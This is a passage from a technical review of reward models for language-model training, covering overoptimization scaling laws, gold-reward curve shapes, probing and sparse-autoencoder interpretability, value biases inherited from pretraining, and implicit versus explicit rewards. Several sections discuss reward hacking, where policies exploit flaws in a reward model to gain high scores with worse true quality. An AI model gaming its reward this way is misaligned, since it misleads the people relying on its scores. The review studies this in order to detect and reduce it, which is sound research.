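Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of this bound, so the gain scales roughly as the square root of min(log *M*, *K*). It rises with optimization until *K* is about log(*pM*), and after that only more data can increase it.

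In this model, the curve flattens but doesn't fall, because the ideal proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward of any policy then equals its average gold reward, so raising one raises the other. A learner that extends nothing is therefore safe to optimize if its scores account for its uncertainty. For quality to fall, a reward model has to be confidently wrong about something, either because it extends some pattern from its training data or because it gives high scores more or less by accident.

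### Does the law describe real reward models?

Aouad and colleagues found that *a* + *b*√(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, closely fitted the peak gold scores of their proxies under best-of-*n*, with an *R*² of 0.97 to 0.99 across three proxy sizes. Adding realistic label noise lowered *R*² to about 0.95 or 0.96. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log *M*) rises by only 40%.

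But the proxies can't have worked the way the theory assumes. The team tested them on 128 prompts that were not in the training data, with 8,192 new responses to each. A learner that treated every uncompared response as average would give almost all of these responses the same score, so best-of-*n* would gain nothing. Any gains in this test therefore came from the proxies extending what they had learned to new prompts and responses, although these came from the same sources as the training data.

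Would a learner with shared features produce the same curve? It easily could. Suppose its errors on new responses act like independent normal noise, and the variance of that noise is 20,000/*M* times the variance of the gold reward. More data then steadily improve the shared features. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{M}{M+20{,}000}},$$

which rises from 0.17 at 600 comparisons to 0.97 at 300,000. The gain from best-of-8,192 rises in proportion. If you fit *a* + *b*√(log *M*) to this curve at ten sizes, spaced as in the experiment, *R*² is about 0.986. The constant matters (with 5,000 in place of 20,000, *R*² drops to about 0.94), but a law derived for a learner that extends nothing can clearly fit one that extends quite well.

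The square root isn't clearly the best fit to the data either. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, plain log *M* fitted almost as well, with an *R*² of 0.990 compared with 0.992 for the square root, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The law may still be a useful guide to how much optimization a dataset can support, but it isn't evidence about how the reward model got its scores.

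### What a curve can reveal

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out which shapes a gold-reward curve can take. For best-of-*n*, the average gold reward is

$$\int_0^1 m(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

where *m*(*u*) is the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank *u*. As *n* grows, the weight moves toward the top of the ranking. They describe four shapes. If *m* rises at both ends of the ranking, more samples always help. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the gold reward rises and then falls. If it does the opposite, the gold reward falls first and then recovers, and if *m* falls at both ends, any selection makes things worse.

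The four shapes are a complete list only if *m* changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues go too far when they state in their theorem that no other shape is possible for any bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The average gold reward is 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to search for the best number of samples, and a search that assumes one peak can miss a second.

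Their formula also shows that we can learn little about concepts from a curve. The gold reward at every *n* depends only on *m*, an average that leaves out everything else about the responses. If a reward model's top-scoring responses are bad on average, the curve falls in the same way whether they are padded, full of apologies or gibberish. The same is true whether the model has extended a wrong rule with perfect consistency or has no rule and scores erratically, as in the example with the mediocre responses.

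A fall in true quality doesn't show that the reward model lacks the right concept. A proxy could rank 99.9% of responses perfectly but put the worst 0.1% at the top. By most ordinary standards it has learned what a good response is, yet true quality collapses when a policy is optimized against it. Conversely, true quality can keep rising under a proxy that only rewards length, if longer responses are better up to 300 words and the policy never writes more than that.

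A falling curve shows that the responses with the very highest scores are worse than those with slightly lower scores. This rules out two explanations, simple normal noise and a learner that treats everything unfamiliar as average. To narrow the cause further, researchers have to look at which responses scored highest and find out what in the reward model raised their scores.

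## What do probes find inside reward models?

Researchers can search a reward model's internal state for concepts such as harm. The model extends such a concept beyond its training data only if the concept can be recovered from that state, the model's score depends on it, and the score still tracks it for responses unlike those researchers used to find it.

In the toy case, the state contains both an answer's length, *L*, and its quality, *C*. If the head put all its weight on *L*, a probe could still read *C* from the state, but the score would not depend on it. With equal weights, the score would depend on *C* but still overrate the 600-word answer.

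### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

A linear probe estimates the probability that a response has some property, such as being harmful, by σ(*v*·*h* + *c*), where *h* is the network's internal state. Researchers freeze the network and fit *v* and *c* to labelled examples. The reward head does nearly the same calculation, so a probe can learn shortcuts from its own training data just as the head can.

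A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a long list of directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and approximates each state as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where only a few of the activations *z<sub>i</sub>* differ from zero. To find out what a feature means, researchers (or a language model) read the passages that activate it most. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of these methods, warns that the list may not include the concept a researcher is looking for.

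Both tools only read the state, so researchers have to change the model's activations to test what the score depends on. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two responses, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the score changes. In *steering*, they add a multiple of some direction to the state.

### Six properties, one of them clearly readable

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MRMBench, from responses that people had rated for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model, fitted a linear probe for each property to the state just before the head, and tested each probe on about 1,000 held-out responses. The table gives the probes' accuracies, in percent, for a general language model and two reward models on the easier version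 of the benchmark, which has two labels per property.

| Property | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

GPM, a reward model built on the Llama model in the first column, averages 79.6%, and the Llama model averages 75.2%. Huo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps a model represent what people prefer. (They are unclear about the Llama model. In one place they describe it as trained on preference data, and in another they contrast it with a model that was.)

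Five of the models in the full results score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and another reward model, UltraRM-13B, has almost the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, with five of them in a different order. Unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely by chance. The most likely explanation is that these probes ignored the state and always gave the most common label. If so, a probe could score about 91% on complexity and 72% on helpfulness without using the state, and GPM's probes clearly beat this baseline only on harmlessness, where they score 90.9% against 54.5%. The other properties may still be readable from the state, because the team trained each probe for only one pass through its data.

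A harder version with three labels per property lowers GPM's average to 67.0%. Huo and colleagues used this version to test whether probe accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, then trained a policy against each with PPO. For every property, the correlation between the reward model's probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the reward models differed only in which of two base models they started from and how much data they were trained on. More data could improve both probe accuracy and win rates even if the reward scores didn't depend on the probed properties.

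### How a probe got 84.5% by mistake

Probe accuracies can also be badly wrong, as *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows by correcting its own earlier results. Kirin froze Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs each token through the same layers four times and had not been trained as a reward model. Kirin then ran pairs of replies from HH-RLHF through it and tried to predict from its internal states which reply a person had preferred.

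The first version, from April 2026, reported 95.2% accuracy for a small nonlinear network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The November 2026 version reports 64.7% and 61.5%.

The nonlinear network took both replies as input together and had learned to favor whichever came first. In the original test, the preferred reply always came first. In a rerun, the network's accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second, because it chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. Averaging its scores over both orders removes this bias and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

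The linear probe had a different problem because it was often tested on pairs it had already trained on. For each pair, Kirin had taken the difference between the two states, Δ, and made one row of Δ labelled "preferred" and another of −Δ labelled "rejected". A probe with no constant term gives the two rows opposite scores, since *v*·(−Δ) = −*v*·Δ, so if it gets one right it must get the other right too. The random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping both rows of a pair in the same set removes the leak.

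The second version had an error in the other direction, which lowered the linear probe's accuracy by about five points. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, and the software cut off the ends of long conversations, which made some pairs identical. Other pairs were identical to begin with. Together these made up 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and Kirin counted every one as an error.

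With these errors fixed, a linear probe can predict preference, but only weakly. Always choosing the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time, so the probe is finding something besides length.

Mirrored rows are a common design. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) use them in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* to compare policies before and after six kinds of preference training. KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected responses easier to separate, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in two of the three model families. The probe accuracies behind these results are trustworthy only if both rows of each pair stayed on the same side of the train-test split. The results also concern policies, whose internal states may differ from a reward model's.

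### One direction for several personas

The most thorough test of a preference probe also used language models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and recorded which one the model chose to do. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then fitted a linear probe that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

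On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on the states of a separate text-embedding model, which mostly reflect what a task is about, did worse. In Gemma, the correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2, and it leveled off at a little over 0.8 between layers 26 and 35.

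The team then instructed Gemma to adopt six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist, and applied the probe it had fitted to the ordinary assistant. The sadist's utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences would have had a weak negative correlation with the sadist's. Instead, the correlation was +0.24. In all 42 combinations of fitting a probe to one persona and testing it on another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas would explain. So the personas share some of their representation of preference, but far from all of it. When the team fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist instead of prompting it, the probes barely transferred, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05 in the two directions. Probes did transfer for smaller fine-tuned characters built on Llama-3.1-8B.

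Steering on Gemma added the probe's direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. As the strength went from negative to positive, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In a pilot on Qwen, the probe predicted preferences slightly more accurately than on Gemma, but steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points.

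Unlike adding the direction, deleting it from every token's state had little effect, and Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of cases. Deleting a random direction changed more choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation of a choice is spread over many directions, so the rest can make up for the missing one. Steering therefore shows that a direction can control the output without showing that the model normally relies on it.

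### What a reward model's score depends on

With a reward model, researchers know exactly which direction determines the score, because it is the direction of the head's weights *w*. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, takes advantage of this. A transformer layer has two blocks, an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the state, so the final state is a sum, and the score (ignoring normalization) is a sum too:

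$$r = b + w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\text{blocks}} w \cdot m_k,$$

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the initial state and *m<sub>k</sub>* is what block *k* adds. Reading off the terms *w*·*m<sub>k</sub>* is called *attribution*. It needs only one run of the model per response.

Nadaf applied it to about 695 pairs on each of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses along *w* reaches half its final size about 90% of the way through the model's 32 layers, whether the pair tests helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, the gap reaches that point 64% to 78% of the way through, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair.

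The 90% figure shows when Skywork's preference between responses appears along *w*, the direction that the head reads. Earlier layers could already contain the preference along a different direction. Gilg and colleagues found this in Gemma, where the early layers' probe directions were close to perpendicular to the later ones even though both predicted preference. A probe fitted to each layer of Skywork might therefore find the preference well before the last few layers.

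Attribution assigns most of the score to the final layers, and the last feed-forward block is among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category reported. Patching gives a different result. For one helpfulness pair on Skywork, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points, the most of any block, but swapping its output between the two responses barely changed the score. Swapping the first feed-forward block's output changed the score by 30 points.

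To compare the two methods, Nadaf ranked all 64 blocks by each and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement, and 0 no relationship. The average correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, because patching every block takes about half an hour per pair. Three pairs are too few to establish a negative correlation, but enough to show that attribution can't replace patching.

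Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, where other parts of the model compensate when a late block changes. That can't be right for the last feed-forward block, because only the final normalization and the head come after it. Perhaps the block adds about the same amount to both responses. A block that adds 5.6 points to one and 5.5 to the other contributes a lot to each score, but swapping its outputs changes the score by only 0.1. The large effect of the first block may not mean much either, because its output still closely reflects individual words. Patching it partly replaces one response's text with the other's, and the score depends on the text.

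Nadaf also steered the reward models along six concept directions. In Skywork, the score rose linearly for each, by 0.7 to 1.0 points per unit of steering, with agreement having the largest effect and hedging the smallest. Nadaf takes this linearity as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction, at least locally. However, for all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and *w*. We would expect this if the added direction passed straight through to a linear head, which would respond linearly to any direction. Steering toward confidence and steering toward hedging also both raise the score, though the two are nearly opposites, so the directions probably share something other than the concepts they are named after.

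Fein and colleagues' removal of the padding direction is better evidence of dependence, because it reduced the length bias on real responses.

### Editing features and training data

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score depends on named features by design. They trained a sparse autoencoder on general text at the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the layers above it, and put a linear head directly on the features:

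$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

They then trained the head and the lower layers on preference pairs. SARM's largest version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly higher than every model they compared it with. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with random weights of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%, so features learned from general text help predict preferences.

GPT-4o labeled SARM's features based on passages that activate them. A feature labeled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one labeled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. These weights may not show that SARM rewards ethics, because the passages that activate the second feature include a plain closing line that invites further questions. The feature may instead respond to the way careful assistants usually talk, and rewarding it could be a shortcut, like the reward for apologies.

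To test control over the score, the team used the safety part of RM-Bench to find the feature most associated with safe responses. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. The preferred responses to safety prompts scored higher, and the scores of all other responses hardly changed as a group. Because of how SARM computes scores, they had to change wherever the feature was active. The more informative result is that the feature activated on the right responses in the second benchmark. But "all other responses" combines the rejected safety responses with everything from the other subjects. If the rejected safety responses also scored higher, the overall distribution might not show it, and SARM would have become no better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones.

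In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used features to edit the training data instead. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' internal states. They looked for features that were much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and kept the 32 that GPT-4o rated as most relevant to safety. They used those features to score how strongly each training pair favored safe behavior, flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter model on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, in percent.

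| Labels flipped | How the team chose them | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | SAFER features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5% | SAFER features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5% | Largest reward gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% | At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels lowered safety accuracy by 9 points and left chat accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the 4% of pairs that least favored safe behavior raised safety accuracy to 94.2%, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger model.

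These results show that the features identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns safety. They are weaker evidence about how the original reward model computes its score, because the team never changed a feature inside it. A feature could mark clear examples of refusing a dangerous request, and so be an excellent guide to which labels to flip, without affecting the score.

### Tests outside the range

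Very few of these studies tested a probe or feature on material unlike what they used to find it. Huo et al. and Kirin tested their probes on held-out examples from the same datasets. Nadaf tested individual pairs and small amounts of steering. Shi et al. used a new benchmark, but to test retrained reward models rather than the features. SARM's safety feature carried over from one benchmark to another, but both consist of ordinary responses, none from a policy trained against SARM.

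Gilg and colleagues went furthest, and one of their experiments shows why tests within the training range aren't enough. They fitted a probe, deleted its direction from Gemma's states, and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this several times. On new tasks from familiar topics, the later probes were nearly as accurate as the original. On unfamiliar topics, accuracy collapsed after the first deletion. Several directions fitted the familiar tasks, but only one extended well to other subjects, and accuracy on familiar topics was almost useless for identifying it. *L* and *C* in the toy case are related in the same way. The experiment also suggests that the problem can be remedied, since the assistant's probe kept most of its accuracy on subjects absent from its training data. Varied data seems to help too. With the same total number of tasks, fitting a probe to four personas instead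 of one raised its average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

For reward models, the nearest thing to such a test is a set of studies that locate overoptimized responses in the internal state. *InfoRM* (2024) added a compressed layer to a reward model and found that responses GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized lay far from the others there. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found the same pattern on 15 datasets with four language models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used such outliers to compare training methods, and its modified version of PPO produced fewer of them. (Huang and colleagues report that overoptimized responses also look different in the policy's own internal states, though that is evidence about the policy.)

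Huo and colleagues show that distance can be useful in training. They measured how far each response's state lay from the average states for their six properties and skipped responses that were far from all six. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting policy. A policy trained with ordinary PPO won 57.3%, and one trained by skipping the same number of responses at random won 54.3%.

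So overoptimized responses tend to lie outside the usual range of states, and scores there seem less trustworthy. But none of these studies tested whether harm, correctness or any other property could still be read from those states. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) examined individual features in reward models that score reasoning steps. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish steps that exploit the reward model from normal steps, then corrected the scores for those features. It chose the features using examples of the same exploits it was correcting, so those exploits were within the range of its data.

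### The experiment that would test it

A better experiment would fit a probe to ordinary responses and test it on responses from an overoptimized policy. Grade-school mathematics would be a good place to start because a program can check the answers, without relying on a gold reward model that might share the proxy's mistakes.

The researchers would take a reward model and fit a probe for correctness to its states on the starting policy's answers. They would then train a policy against the reward model until accuracy had clearly fallen, and collect its answers. For each problem, they would compare correct and incorrect answers from this policy and check how often the reward model and the probe each scored the correct one higher. Finally, they would fit a second probe to some of the new answers and test it on the rest. If the score had failed, the two probes would help to explain why:

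| Original probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The state contains correctness, and the head misreads it |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The state contains correctness, but ordinary answers did not reveal the right direction |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The state does not contain correctness in a form that a linear head could use |

Researchers can easily mistake the second row for the third if they don't refit the probe. In the toy case, a quality probe fitted to the short training answers would overrate the 600-word answer, as the head does, even though the state contains the correct value. The first two rows would support the mixed view, and the third would support a local fit.

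The refitted probe takes thousands of numbers as input, so it could learn a quirk of this one policy, such as a template the policy uses only when it has no solution. The researchers should test the probe on a second policy, trained separately against the same reward model. They should also keep all the answers to a problem on the same side of the train-test split, and compare the probe with one fitted to the states of an unrelated text-embedding model.

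To test whether the score still depended on correctness, researchers could move the new answers' states along the probe's direction, by no more than the natural difference between correct and incorrect answers, and check whether the score changed as it does for ordinary answers. They would have to do this several layers before the head, because a linear head responds to any direction that isn't perpendicular to *w*.

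Even a clear result in the first row would make the probe look somewhat better than it is. Training pushed the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, but nothing pushed it toward answers that the probe overrates. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to train a policy against the probe.

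## How much of a reward model's extension comes from pretraining?

A concept that a reward model represents internally could have come from its preference pairs or from the pretrained language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that pretraining text exceeds preference data by many orders of magnitude. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives 80,000 pairs for one Skywork reward model and more than 2.4 million for InternLM2-7B-Reward. Where the pairs don't determine how scores should extend beyond the training data, pretraining may determine it.

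The toy case shows how this could happen. The head computes *w<sub>L</sub>L* + *w<sub>C</sub>C*, and length *L* equals quality *C* on every training answer. Suppose a language model represents quality three times as strongly as length, so that its internal state contains 3*C* and *L*. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the weight on 3*C* three times as fast as the weight on *L*, and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the effective weight on *C*. Quality therefore ends up with nine times the influence of length, giving effective weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of one half each. A language model that represents length more strongly would give length more influence.

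| Represented more strongly | Score at 200 words | Score at 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, by 3 to 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 |
| Length, by 3 to 1 | 2 | 5.4 |

The true quality of the 600-word answer is 0. All three reward models learned from the same comparisons and fit them equally well, but the first model's score for that answer is close to 0 and the third's is far from it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs, which suggests that something similar happens in practice. But those runs differed only by chance, so there was no reason to expect the disagreements to favor particular values. Christian and colleagues looked for differences that do favor particular values.

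### "Love" and "Freedom"

In *exhaustive token search*, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt, so the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. Earlier work used this method with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

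In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested whether this difference extends beyond two words. They took ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified as *agency* or *communion* words. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "love", concern relationships.

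On the question about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If two groups of scores are normally distributed and differ by that much, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The Gemma models' top ten had five communion words and no agency words.

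The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A reward model that gave the token "love" a high score whatever the question would also rank it highly as the worst thing, so the reversal suggests that the scores reflect something like a value. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral themes. The differences for words about care reversed as expected, but those for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity were the same for both kinds of question, so they may reflect only a bias toward certain words.

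Another weakness of the comparison is that model size could explain some of the difference, since three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion. To address this, Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models and trained their own reward models.

### The same split before preference training

The language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split as the reward models in the probabilities they assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers, with the same reversal for the worst thing. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been through pretraining.

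They then searched the whole vocabulary for the words that most distinguish the two families. The obvious measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a token, but it gives extreme values for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where *p* is the token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. A token that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.44. A junk token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger log ratio, but scores only about 0.000003.

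On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a text-formatting token. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger models evidently don't converge on a single answer.

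### How much preference data removes the difference?

In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset, the difference between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same to the end. Among the words whose scores changed most, "choice" rose in the Gemma model and "families" rose in the Llama model, which brought the two models closer together.

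They varied the size of a second dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the final difference, and they estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more, which is larger than the whole Skywork dataset. Reward models built on Qwen favored communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and the difference between Qwen and each of the other two families remained even at the largest data size.

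Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team had added a penalty to preserve each language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, similarly keeps a reward model's internal states close to those of the original model. It made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar datasets, but preserving a base model's useful features may also preserve its biases. No experiment has yet separated these two effects.

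Christian and colleagues trained all their reward models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, so full fine-tuning might remove an inherited difference with less data. One-word answers are also unlike what a chat assistant normally writes, though the team notes that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found the same kind of difference.

This is good evidence of structured extension. Very few preference pairs can have been about the greatest thing ever, yet the scores for whole families of words moved together and reversed when the question was reversed. Scores that depended on accidents of training would not do that. But both models were trained on the same pairs, so the pairs can't explain why one model favors agency and the other communion. The results also don't show that either model is wrong, because nobody asked the people who judged the pairs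 which word they would choose.

### Two ways to read a reward

A different kind of experiment keeps the language model and the comparisons fixed and changes only how the reward is computed. An *explicit* reward model applies a linear head to the internal state, as in the rest of this discussion. An *implicit* one uses the language model's own probabilities, as DPO does:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = w \cdot h(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

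Here *h*(*x*, *y*) is the state after the model has processed prompt *x* and response *y*, π is the trained language model and π<sub>0</sub> is the original.

Implicit reward models usually extend less well beyond their training data than explicit ones. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested both under five distribution shifts and found the implicit one less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at most. One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because raising the reward of a correct answer also means learning to write it.

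Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and found that it fails. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, but the implicit model never wrote a correct route. It could recognize routes it couldn't write because the implicit reward depends on how much a route's probability has changed. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to twenty in a billion, the route's reward rises by 3 points when β is 1, but the model will still almost never produce it.

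Their own explanation is that an implicit reward depends on the particular words in a response. Suppose the training pairs rank "yes" above "no", and a test compares "sure" with "nope". For simplicity, assume each answer is a single token and training doesn't change the internal states.

A language model has one output vector for each token. The probability of a token depends on how well its vector matches the state *before* the token, compared with the other tokens' vectors. When the loss compares "yes" with "no", the other tokens' contributions cancel, so training moves only the vectors for "yes" and "no". The vectors for "sure" and "nope" never change, and the difference between their rewards stays at zero, so the implicit reward model can rank them no better than chance.

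The explicit reward model reads the state *after* the answer. A training step moves the head's weights in the direction *h*(yes) − *h*(no). This raises the reward of "sure" relative to "nope" whenever

$$\big(h(\text{sure}) - h(\text{nope})\big) \cdot \big(h(\text{yes}) - h(\text{no})\big) > 0.$$

If pretraining has given words with similar meanings similar states, the preference carries over to words that never appeared in the comparisons.

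In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement, using four ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. Training an implicit model can lower the probability of other wordings that would fit in the same place, so a paraphrase of a preferred response may lose reward. This time they trained the entire network, so the result doesn't depend on holding its states fixed.

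### Which changes hurt which reading

They also ran a more realistic comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback's general chat comparisons, and the other on RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
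| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat pairs | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row fits their explanation best. Razin and colleagues treat the other benchmark as the same subject in different words, and the explicit reward models stayed almost perfectly accurate on it while the implicit ones fell to chance accuracy. The chat results are less clear because the explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, but the rewording also reduced their accuracy more, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4 for the implicit models.

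The result was different when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit reward models were ten points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, but the probabilities evidently contain something useful that the head doesn't capture. Pretrained features don't guarantee extension, though. After training on mathematics, neither kind did better than chance on chat and code, even though an explicit reward model was 99% accurate on mathematics solutions.

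The comparisons in these experiments never showed that "sure" means much the same as "yes", so an explicit reward model that gets this right must be using what the language model already represented. This supports the half of the mixed view that places concepts in the language model's internal state. When two reward models share the same comparisons and language model, any difference in how they extend a concept must come from how they read that state. The experiments also show that a linear head, the usual way of reading it, can extend a preference to new wording, at least for something as simple as agreement. It is much less certain that a linear head can do this for helpfulness.

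### Policy evidence: what cheese preferences teach

Several studies of policies are relevant to the same question, but they examine how a language model behaves rather than how a reward model scores. They can therefore only suggest what reward models might do.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about how it is supposed to behave and why. The team gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B different documents. One set explained a list of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by the value placed on affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences.

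The first copy came to prefer affordable art, fashion and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats contributed by bringing out the value that the documents had linked to them.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study, the documents had to present the behavior as a consequence of the value. Mentioning the two together was not enough. Ordinary pretraining text may rarely make this connection so explicitly, so it may not steer fine-tuning as strongly.

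*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which models choose ships for trading runs by either following a fictional charter or maximizing profit. When the 8,192 fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, the models' choices depended on which documents they had trained on earlier. Models trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

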